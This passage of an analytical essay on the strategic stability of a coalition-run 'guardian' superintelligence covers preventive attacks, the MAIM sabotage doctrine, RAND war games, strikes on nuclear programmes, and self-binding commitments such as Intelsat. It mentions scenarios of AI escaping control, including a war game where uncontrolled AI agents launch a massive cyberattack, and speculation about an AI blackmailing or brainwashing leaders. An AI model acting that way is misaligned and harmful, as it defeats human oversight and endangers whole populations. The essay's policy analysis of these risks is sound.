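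In the condition above, s therefore never falls to 0.05 for a nuclear-armed state. If the state's missiles let it count on 40 per cent of later benefits, waiting is worth 4.6, and the state does better not to attack.

But Fearon's argument is strongest when applied to territory and invasion, and a guardian doesn't need to conquer anyone. It might only try to shut down a rival's laboratory. The rival could threaten nuclear war in response, but the threat is believable only if its leaders consider the laboratory vital. Fearon also concedes that he doesn't know what a state could do against an AI able to brainwash or blackmail its leaders. He thinks it fanciful that an AI could control what most people believe. A superintelligence might prove him wrong, although nobody has shown that such control is possible.

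Mueller objects that even if Fearon is right about the weapons, stability depends on what leaders believe about them. A government that wrongly puts s at 0.05 will attack just as readily as one that is correct. Governments' usual scepticism may therefore make an attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss the whole danger as science fiction because they have no experience of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, adds that more influential people in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

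China may have other reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and make better use of them. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

If excluded states saw an intelligence explosion under way, leaders who had ignored the danger for years would have to decide within weeks whether to attack. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to be able to follow what happens inside American AI projects, so an intelligence explosion there would probably not stay secret. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear-armed states would be especially likely to risk war if they could see one happening. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather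 than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

Fearon and Mueller disagree more about which facts to emphasise than about how governments would behave. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely, but accepts that fear could start a war in a crisis if each side thought the other might strike first. Mueller expects leaders to avoid knowingly taking large risks, and he thinks major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter. He worries more about small, deniable attacks. On the evidence so far, a cyberattack on the guardian project is much more plausible than a missile attack.

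The disagreement gives the coalition an awkward choice about what to say in public. If Fearon is right, the coalition can honestly tell the rival that its missiles will still protect it, but then the guardian can't fully enforce its mandate against a nuclear-armed state. If the coalition says the guardian will be decisive, it may persuade its own voters to pay for the guardian, but it also gives the rival a reason to attack. Import AI describes a similar problem for people who advise governments, because a preventive attack may become more tempting as leaders understand powerful AI better. Mueller advises the leader of the race not to oversell AGI, though he admits that companies seeking investment have every reason to oversell it.

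Shared control may slightly reduce an excluded state's incentive to attack first. Mueller suggests in a footnote that even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure it, if American allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. The reassurance would be greater if those allies could block an attack than if the United States held a majority of the votes.

### What players did in simulated crises

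RAND has used role-playing exercises to study how officials might react to a crisis. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a course of action to the president. The players don't have to prepare, and researchers take notes on the discussion.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they considered measures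 that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

In the second scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran this exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, so a government that had already retaliated against China would have hit the wrong target.

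The exercises support Mueller's view that beliefs drive decisions, since different players faced with the same facts recommended opposite policies. They are weaker evidence about how an excluded state would act, because everyone played an American official and nobody had to decide from Beijing's side whether to attack a project that was pulling ahead. Players in a two-hour game also know that no one will die if they are wrong, which may make them bolder than real officials. The second scenario is still a useful warning for a guardian coalition. If its systems began to fail, the coalition might blame the excluded rival for something its own AI had done.

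### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack another country's nuclear programme. These decisions are the best available tests of the theory, because a nuclear bomb, like a guardian AI, can change the balance of power within a few years.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy was so worried about the programme that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, then argued that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. The Americans also knew too little about the programme to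 be sure of destroying it. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

This fits the condition well, because success was doubtful, an attack might have started a war in Asia, and the United States could count on remaining far stronger than China whatever happened. The advisers also agreed to look closely at attacking the nuclear sites if a war with China began for other reasons, since most of the harm they risked by attacking would already have happened. The Soviet Union had a similar debate in 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Americans discouraged the idea, and the Soviet Union never attacked the sites.

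On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The strike was likely to succeed because the target was a single building above ground, and Iraq was unlikely to retaliate because it was already at war with Iran. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that an Iraqi nuclear bomb would threaten his country's existence.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's weapons programme is still disputed. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme ten years later, and some people credit the raid for that. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the programme had been hesitant before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein backed a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which was harder to find. If she is right, Israel's raid made Iraq more determined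 to build a bomb.

Governments sometimes attack for a delay much shorter than the six years in the example above, perhaps because they expect to be able to strike again. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined nine days later and hit the underground plant at Fordow with heavy bombs that Israel did not have. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah the year before, which made an attack look less dangerous. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again.

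In all these cases, the state that attacked or considered attacking was the stronger side and already had nuclear weapons. That agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies, since Israel was defending its position as the only nuclear power in the Middle East. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a larger set of cases from 1941 to 2000. They found that states are more likely to attack or consider attacking when they feel highly threatened by the country building the bomb, and that they will accept substantial costs to stop it. This suggests that s, the future leaders expect if they wait, may matter more to them than c.

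States that thought they were behind have mostly attacked when they were already at war. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos working for Britain destroyed heavy-water equipment at Vemork, because the Allies feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb. Germany was not ahead, so the attack also supports Mueller's point about beliefs. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, a week into its war with Iraq, and did little damage.

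Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the closest precedent for an excluded state attacking a stronger coalition in peacetime, though its target was a fleet rather than a weapons project. Mueller cites the attack as an example of strategic desperation. The United States and its allies had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer, and the Japanese navy had enough for perhaps two years. American shipyards were also building a fleet that Japan could never match. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they thought waiting would be worse.

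A coalition could provoke an attack by imposing an embargo too early. In the first example, the rival received everything in the current year, and a 15 per cent chance of success was too low to justify attacking. If the coalition cuts off the rival's chips and trade, so that x falls to 0.2, and the rival expects nothing later, waiting is worth only 0.2. Attacking with the same 15 per cent chance is worth 0.5, so it becomes the better choice even though it will probably fail.

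## Standing threats to sabotage the leading project

A state that fears a guardian AI can threaten to sabotage it instead of attacking at once. The threat succeeds if it leads the project's owners to stop short of some line, so that the state never has to carry it out. The owners must believe both that sabotage will follow if they cross the line and that it won't if they stop.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

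Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their 2025 strategy around such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it can use the AI to dominate them if it keeps control, and the AI may destroy everyone if it doesn't. They therefore expect rivals to try to disable the project whether or not they have a doctrine for doing so, and hope that clear warnings can lead to a stable arrangement.

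The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop the next generation of AI with full autonomy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from current research, in which AI assists people. Rivals would use espionage to watch for a recursion. If they saw one coming, they would start with covert sabotage of training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally, perhaps, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the project's owners a chance to back down before the next.

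Restraint should follow because nobody gains by racing towards something that a rival will break before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to break. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want states to preserve this vulnerability by agreeing on inspections and not hardening their projects drastically. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the three original authors, also urges Washington to expand its capacity for cyberattack.

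The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anybody. Nuclear powers let each other keep missiles and threaten to respond if someone fires them.

### Is losing the project a punishment?

The most basic objection comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are equally bad for the state, it may as well defy the threat and hope to avoid sabotage.

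Suppose that a finished guardian is worth 10 more to the coalition than stopping, that sabotage succeeds with probability q, and that a sabotaged coalition ends up worse off by k than if it had stopped. The coalition does better to continue when

(1 − q) × 10 > q × k

Suppose the guardian is worth 10 to the leading project, q is the chance that sabotage stops the project, and k is the additional harm the project suffers if it is stopped. If k is zero, the project should continue even when q is 0.9. At that q, a k of just over 1.1 is enough to deter it, and the money wasted on a trillion-dollar training run might be a large enough loss. If q is 0.5, k must exceed 10, so the rival has to threaten harm greater than the guardian's full value.

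*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) shifts from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment if sabotage is unreliable. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the other side in other ways and is usually less stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state must spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals threaten only the riskiest ones. If it ignores repeated warnings, it also reveals its intentions. These are real benefits, but they only slow a guardian's development, and its owners might still finish it.

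### Where the line is, and who can see it

Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, since a leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does with only high-level supervision has risen rapidly, and a rival that had promised to act against "automated research" would have struggled to decide what percentage should trigger action.

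Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. IAPS adds that Russia doesn't know what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, yet would probably send more if it knew that nobody would respond. But while a government can easily leave a power grid alone, an AI company moves closer to a recursion just by doing its ordinary work, and it may not know from a vague threat when to stop.

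Even a precise line is useless if the rival can't see whether the coalition has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American equivalents. The opposite error is just as dangerous. A country might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, and a rival might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

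False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that a recursion is under way in one of every 50 cases that spies examine. If they recognise 90 per cent of recursions but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the harmless cases, only about 16 per cent of their alarms are correct. A state that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless project about five times out of six.

AI may make this worse. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that US forces prepared to intercept the ship by force because of the report. The case shows how quickly a bad report can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash, although it did not involve superintelligence.

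Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't yet observe. There may also be too little time to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough if rivals notice it near the start.

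### What sabotage can destroy

If sabotage spoils a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy and continue. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

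But slowing the leader may be enough. If the coalition is six months ahead and sabotage halves its speed, a rival working at full speed catches up in a year. IAPS suggests that a rival could also hide malicious code in the coalition's models, or merely claim to have done so. The coalition might then be afraid to use its guardian for military work.

Sabotage through hacking is also much less likely to start a war than a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) therefore warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack, rivals can threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. The coalition faces a trade-off, since the weaknesses that let a rival's hackers slow the guardian might also let them steal it.

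### Can the victim make threats too?

The owners of a guardian can answer a threat of sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case the United States could continue its project despite their threat.

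If neither side gives way, sabotage can grow into war. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near-paranoid intensity. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that superintelligence creates anyway. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They are probably right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a public doctrine could still increase it by committing leaders to act on poor evidence.

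Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it sabotages American AI enough to cause at least six months' delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 per cent that the threats work. The figures are guesses, but they suggest that neither side should count on MAIM. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

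### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also gather better intelligence on those programmes and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and data centres hard to damage by dispersing equipment, strengthening cyberdefences and preparing to operate through disruption. A potential attacker would then expect to gain little and to face retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States, with more emphasis on countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

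The proposal rests on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one state can disarm another. If he is right, the proposal seems clearly better than MAIM. But a guardian coalition would seek the very decisive lead that he thinks won't occur. If it gained that lead, its well-protected data centres would reassure its members but frighten everyone else. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act differently if a single, profound threshold appeared.

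### When the target is a coalition

A coalition's data centres lie in several countries, which makes a finished guardian harder to stop. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one site, and the guardian can run from any of four, the chance of stopping it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Training is easier to interrupt if it needs all four sites at once, because the rival then has to disable only one. Its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 99 per cent. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a flaw in software that all the members share could bring down every site together.

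An attack on one host may also lead the other members to retaliate, so a rival will prefer to attack the host that the others seem least willing to fight for. Suppose that retaliation by the whole coalition would do the rival 10 units of harm, and that it is certain to follow an attack on American soil but only 30 per cent likely after an attack on a small member. The expected harm to the rival is then 10 in the first case and 3 in the second. Destroying a small host's share of the computers might barely delay the guardian, but it could frighten other hosts into demanding a pause.

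Hosting data centres has already exposed the Gulf states to attack. The day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran in 2026, Iran sent drones against American data centres in the region. More than six months later, Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge data-centre complex planned in Abu Dhabi. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026).

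Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in the data centres as a test of loyalty and then using them for military purposes. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military power with economic harm. Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a rival would start a war over one. They show that a state can hit its enemy's computers by attacking a weaker partner that hosts them, and that repairs can take a long time. But a guardian's owners could move its model weights to other regions, as Amazon told its customers to do with their data.

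A coalition may also respond to threats differently from a single state. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a leader's allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, because they too would suffer if it got out of control. Some members might therefore welcome a rival's warning as an argument for slowing down. Under MacAskill's voting rules, however, the United States could ignore those members on everyday questions, including the pace of training.

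### A switch for every participant

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) would make sabotage a right of member states rather than a threat between enemies. A new international organisation would gather most of the computers used for frontier AI in a few closely monitored places and coordinate the development of safe AI there. It would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority after the Second World War.

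The organisation could punish violations by cutting a state off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from ordinary computing power. Member states could also stop dangerous work themselves, even if someone had captured the organisation. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent could switch off computers remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could fire missiles at the data centres, which would be far from cities so that few people would die.

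The low threshold is meant to stop a group of states from shielding a dangerous project while preventing a handful from abusing the switch. In a ten-member body, however, 30 per cent is three states, so an excluded rival that joined with two allies could disable the guardian for good or bad reasons, perhaps during a pandemic. Small states would also have less power than the plan's name implies, since they would have votes but few long-range missiles.

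If a guardian's strongest rival can switch it off, the guardian is much less frightening, but it also can't enforce its mandate against that rival. The threat also depends on the switches and missiles continuing to work, even against an AI far more intelligent than the people who built them. The strategy would therefore suit a guardian with modest powers better than one with a decisive strategic advantage.

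France, the United Kingdom and the EU, or any other willing states, could start by forming an open coalition and announcing in advance what would make them intervene. The strategy's supporters think this would persuade the leading powers that racing is self-defeating. They also warn that a desperate Russia might fire conventional and then nuclear missiles at AI facilities if the United States seemed about to dominate it.

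### Pressure from middle powers

A separate proposal gives middle powers a way to apply pressure before anyone considers missile strikes. They would sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence anywhere, including in their own countries, and submit to verification. Supporters argue that without a way to apply pressure, these countries face a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it still respects their sovereignty after it wins.

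Members would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and refuse to buy AI services from them. If an outsider began more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. For the most dangerous research, they would claim a right of self-defence, as they would against an imminent armed attack. All members would act together at thresholds set in advance, so that a superpower couldn't easily single one of them out for revenge.

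The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its people. The EU and Japan together would probably meet the output condition, but they have only about 7 per cent of the world's people, so the agreement would also need India or several other large developing countries.

A coalition-controlled guardian makes the plan much harder to carry out. A middle-power embargo would get most of its force from four suppliers to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. In MacAskill's proposal, all four are founding members of the guardian coalition. If they joined it, the remaining middle powers would have to bargain mainly with access to their markets. Even if the four suppliers took part in the embargo, the plan's supporters concede that economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes total victory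 is close.

### Early and late threats

A rival's threat of sabotage restrains the coalition most easily while the guardian AI is still years away. The coalition can then accept inspections or limits on training without giving up much, and the rival has time to check that the coalition has complied. The rival must also limit its own AI programme, because if it kept racing while the coalition stopped, the coalition would be safer defying the threat.

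The same threat can be dangerous when the guardian is almost finished. Suppose that the coalition is six months from a guardian that can defeat any attack, and that a rival needs three months to confirm that the coalition's AI is recursively improving itself and to prepare sabotage. If the coalition can finish in two months by skipping safety tests and hiding its work, the threat gives it a reason to do so, because it would finish before the rival could act. Knowing this, the rival has reason to attack sooner and on weaker evidence, which would hasten a war.

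A government will make an early threat only if it is already worried. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts don't think their country is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and as late as October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. That leaves time to agree on limits calmly, but it also gives Beijing little reason to make threats until the coalition's lead looks dangerous.

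## How a dominant coalition could bind itself toward outsiders

Besides giving in to threats, a coalition can try to remove the fear behind them by guaranteeing that it won't abuse the guardian. Outsiders will ask what would stop the coalition from breaking that guarantee once nobody can punish it.

Suppose the nine members could have their guardian search any laboratory in Kenya but never do so. They are showing restraint, which they can end at any time. If they announce that they never will search one, they have made a promise, but they may suffer only some embarrassment if they break it. They bind themselves if they give up part of their ability to search, for example by building the guardian so that it can't access Kenyan computers without a key held in Nairobi.

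Governments can benefit from binding themselves. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained firm control over the English crown's finances, and lenders came to trust the government much more. The government's debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, according to Douglass North and Barry Weingast in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). But Parliament had just helped to remove one king and could remove another, and no outsider would have that power over a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage.

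### Why a victor might limit itself

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that strong states sometimes bind themselves out of self-interest. He compares the settlements that followed the wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and the Cold War. A victor can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build institutions whose rules also restrain the victor. If it builds institutions, the victor gives up some freedom of action. In return, weaker states cooperate willingly, so it spends less on coercion, and the rules may still serve its interests after its lead has shrunk. Weaker states accept the bargain because it lowers the risk that the victor will dominate or abandon them.

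Ikenberry's best case is the settlement of 1945. The United States was far richer than any of its allies, yet it tied itself to them through NATO and shared economic institutions. He thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than autocracies, because foreigners can watch how they make policy, lobby the people who make it, and expect it to change slowly.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, reply that institutions don't constrain powerful states. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting his allies, which broke a central rule of the post-war monetary system. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the approval of the UN Security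 Council. Realists can also attribute American restraint towards Europe to the Soviet threat rather than to institutions.

Ikenberry claims only that institutions make abuse harder, not impossible. It becomes harder still as ministries, armies and companies organise their work around the rules. He points out that NATO outlived the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain if the Soviet threat was all that held it together.

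Ikenberry's reply is fairly good for the post-war order but weaker for a guardian coalition. A victor that expects to decline has a reason to lock in fair rules while it can, but a coalition with a superintelligence may expect its lead to grow indefinitely. It may also need other countries' workers, markets and bases less each year, so it would lose little by breaking the rules. By Ikenberry's reasoning, the coalition has the most reason to bind itself before it knows whether it will win.

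His post-war institutions also reassured members far more than they reassured Moscow. The settlement of 1990 is a closer parallel, because a winning alliance then had to reassure a declining nuclear power outside it. In the treaty on German unification, Germany limited its forces to 370,000, and the parties barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. Everyone could check these limits. In February 1990, the US Secretary of State, James Baker, had also told Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would move "not one inch" eastward. Historians dispute whether he meant anything beyond Germany, and the treaty contains no such pledge. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO and did so in 1999, and Russian leaders have complained of a broken promise ever since.

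### A guarantee worth a third

In the earlier example of an excluded rival deciding whether to attack, attacking was worth 4, and waiting was worth 1 for the current year plus 9 times the share of later benefits the rival could count on. A guaranteed share of at least a third therefore removes the reason to attack, since 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4.

A guarantee doesn't have to be certain if it is generous. Suppose the coalition promises the rival a share g of each later year's benefit. Each year there is a chance h that it breaks the promise for good, which leaves the rival with a twentieth. Waiting is then worth

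1 + 9 × 0.05 + (g − 0.05) × r ÷ (1 − r), where r = 0.9 × (1 − h)

The rival prefers to wait as long as the yearly risk stays below these limits:

| Share promised | Highest yearly risk of betrayal |
|---|---|
| A third | 0 |
| 40% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 75% | 12.8% |

A yearly risk of 5.6 per cent means an even chance of betrayal within about twelve years. A rival might accept that risk in exchange for half of everything, because it values the early years most. The numbers are only illustrative, but a coalition that cannot earn much trust should probably offer more. Even half would be hard to offer, because few voters in the member states would want to give that much to the country they fear most.

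Once the coalition has its decisive advantage, the most reliable way to keep the risk that low is for the outsider to retain some power of its own. In the same example, missiles that let the rival count on 40 per cent of later benefits were enough to stop it from attacking. The coalition could therefore bind itself by leaving the rival's nuclear deterrent intact and forgoing the missile defences and submarine-hunting systems that would defeat it.

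The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each limited its missile defences so that the other could always retaliate, and each used satellites to check that the other complied. The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, the United States gave the required six months' notice and then withdrew. This is a strong example for realists, who expect such bargains to last only while the balance of power supports them. However, AI develops so quickly that a guardian coalition might settle for a bargain that lasted far less than thirty years.

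### Benefits for states in good standing

MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty. They fear that the prospect of a world government might otherwise drive outsiders to steal model weights, neglect safety or strike data centres. They are still reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project.

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, countries in good standing get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, some equity, and a commitment that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project decides who is in good standing, so it can withdraw all four benefits with one vote.

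A country given access to the coalition's model would notice at once if the service stopped, but it couldn't easily tell whether it was getting a much weaker model than members use. The owner can also cut off access overnight, as Washington did with Mythos in June 2026. The Next Web describes Mythos, a closed American model that China can't legally use, as the system China fears most, so Beijing presumably wouldn't regard restricted access to a stronger model as much of a guarantee.

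Trade is visible to both sides, and either can stop it. At first the coalition would lose customers and suppliers if it stopped trading. But if AI and robots let its economy outgrow the rest of the world's, trade would matter less to the coalition each year and more to outsiders.

Equity looks more permanent, but the amounts on offer are small. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half by population. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the total. Even if it also bought the entire 23 per cent set aside for later investors, it would own less than a quarter of the project. Other benefits also count towards the third in the example, but equity would leave a large gap. Shareholders could have auditors check the accounts, but only the coalition's own courts could enforce payment.

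The commitment on sovereignty matters most and is the hardest to check. Unlike a tank crossing a border, a guardian that secretly reads a government's messages or influences its officials may leave no trace.

The coalition could make a better gift by giving outsiders something it can't take back, such as vaccine designs and the factories to make them, or tools for finding and fixing software flaws that outsiders run on their own computers. The recipient could test these before relying on them. Such gifts suit the excluded bystander, which mostly wants protection. They help less with the excluded rival, which would be most reassured by having a strong AI of its own, because the guardian exists to prevent that.

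### Open membership

An outsider that can join a coalition has less to fear from it. MacAskill would invite all other countries, and companies worth over a trillion dollars, to buy equity. Anyone can check whether such a coalition admits new members, since each refusal is public.

Some members would still have little influence. The board would include only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the project raises a trillion dollars, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, which few small states could afford. A rich rival could buy a seat, but it would need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision by itself. If China held all of the later investors' 23 per cent and the nine founding members held their 67 per cent, China would have about 26 per cent of the votes.

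The existing members could also undo open membership by selling no more shares or by tightening the conditions. An outsider has the most to gain by joining early, while the project still needs its money and the rules are easier to change. A rival that joined would have to stop its own frontier training at the same time, giving up much of its bargaining power for a minority vote.

### An expiry date, and what happened at Intelsat

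With a sunset clause, the coalition's authority ends on a publicly known date unless the parties renew it. Members can undo the clause by extending the deadline or by continuing to exercise authority after it passes, so its effect depends largely on what happens if nobody agrees on new terms. If the old rules continue, those who benefit from them have reason to stall. If the guardian loses its powers, they have reason to negotiate, but any state that wants the guardian gone has reason to stall.

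The United States, the dominant state in Intelsat, kept a promise to renegotiate with its partners. MacAskill models his project on this satellite organisation, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history in detail. In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but well ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. It committed to a global system before consulting any partner. European governments considered a rival system, realised their technology wasn't good enough, and negotiated together for the best terms they could get.

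The interim Intelsat agreements of August 1964 gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so it also needed some European votes. On certain matters, such as budgets and launches, another 8.5 per cent was enough if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. In practice they made most decisions unanimously. COMSAT, a private company that Washington had set up for the purpose, managed the system.

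In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when everyone expected its lead to have shrunk. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible, but the talks opened on time in February 1969. Japan and Australia suggested a compromise that broke a deadlock, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. They also required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

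The United States gave up its majority roughly as agreed. This is evidence for Ikenberry's view, but conditions were unusually good. Washington needed other countries to build ground stations and to vote for radio frequencies, and it expected its technical lead to fade anyway. Giving up control of telephone and television links also put nobody's survival at risk. Forethought concedes that if American dominance in AI grows, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

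The Soviet Union's case is less encouraging for a guardian coalition. The United States kept the first negotiations away from the UN, partly because it feared that Moscow would delay them. Moscow had little need for a global network, since most of its long-distance communications were domestic, and in 1971 it launched its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Intelsat's members could tolerate a second satellite network because it threatened nobody. The Soviet Union didn't have to trust Intelsat's promises because it was free to build a substitute, which a guardian coalition would forbid outsiders to do.

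Intelsat also lost the support of rich countries when they no longer needed it. Fibre-optic cables competed with its satellites, the end of the Cold War removed the United States' original motive for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### A halt switch in an outsider's hands

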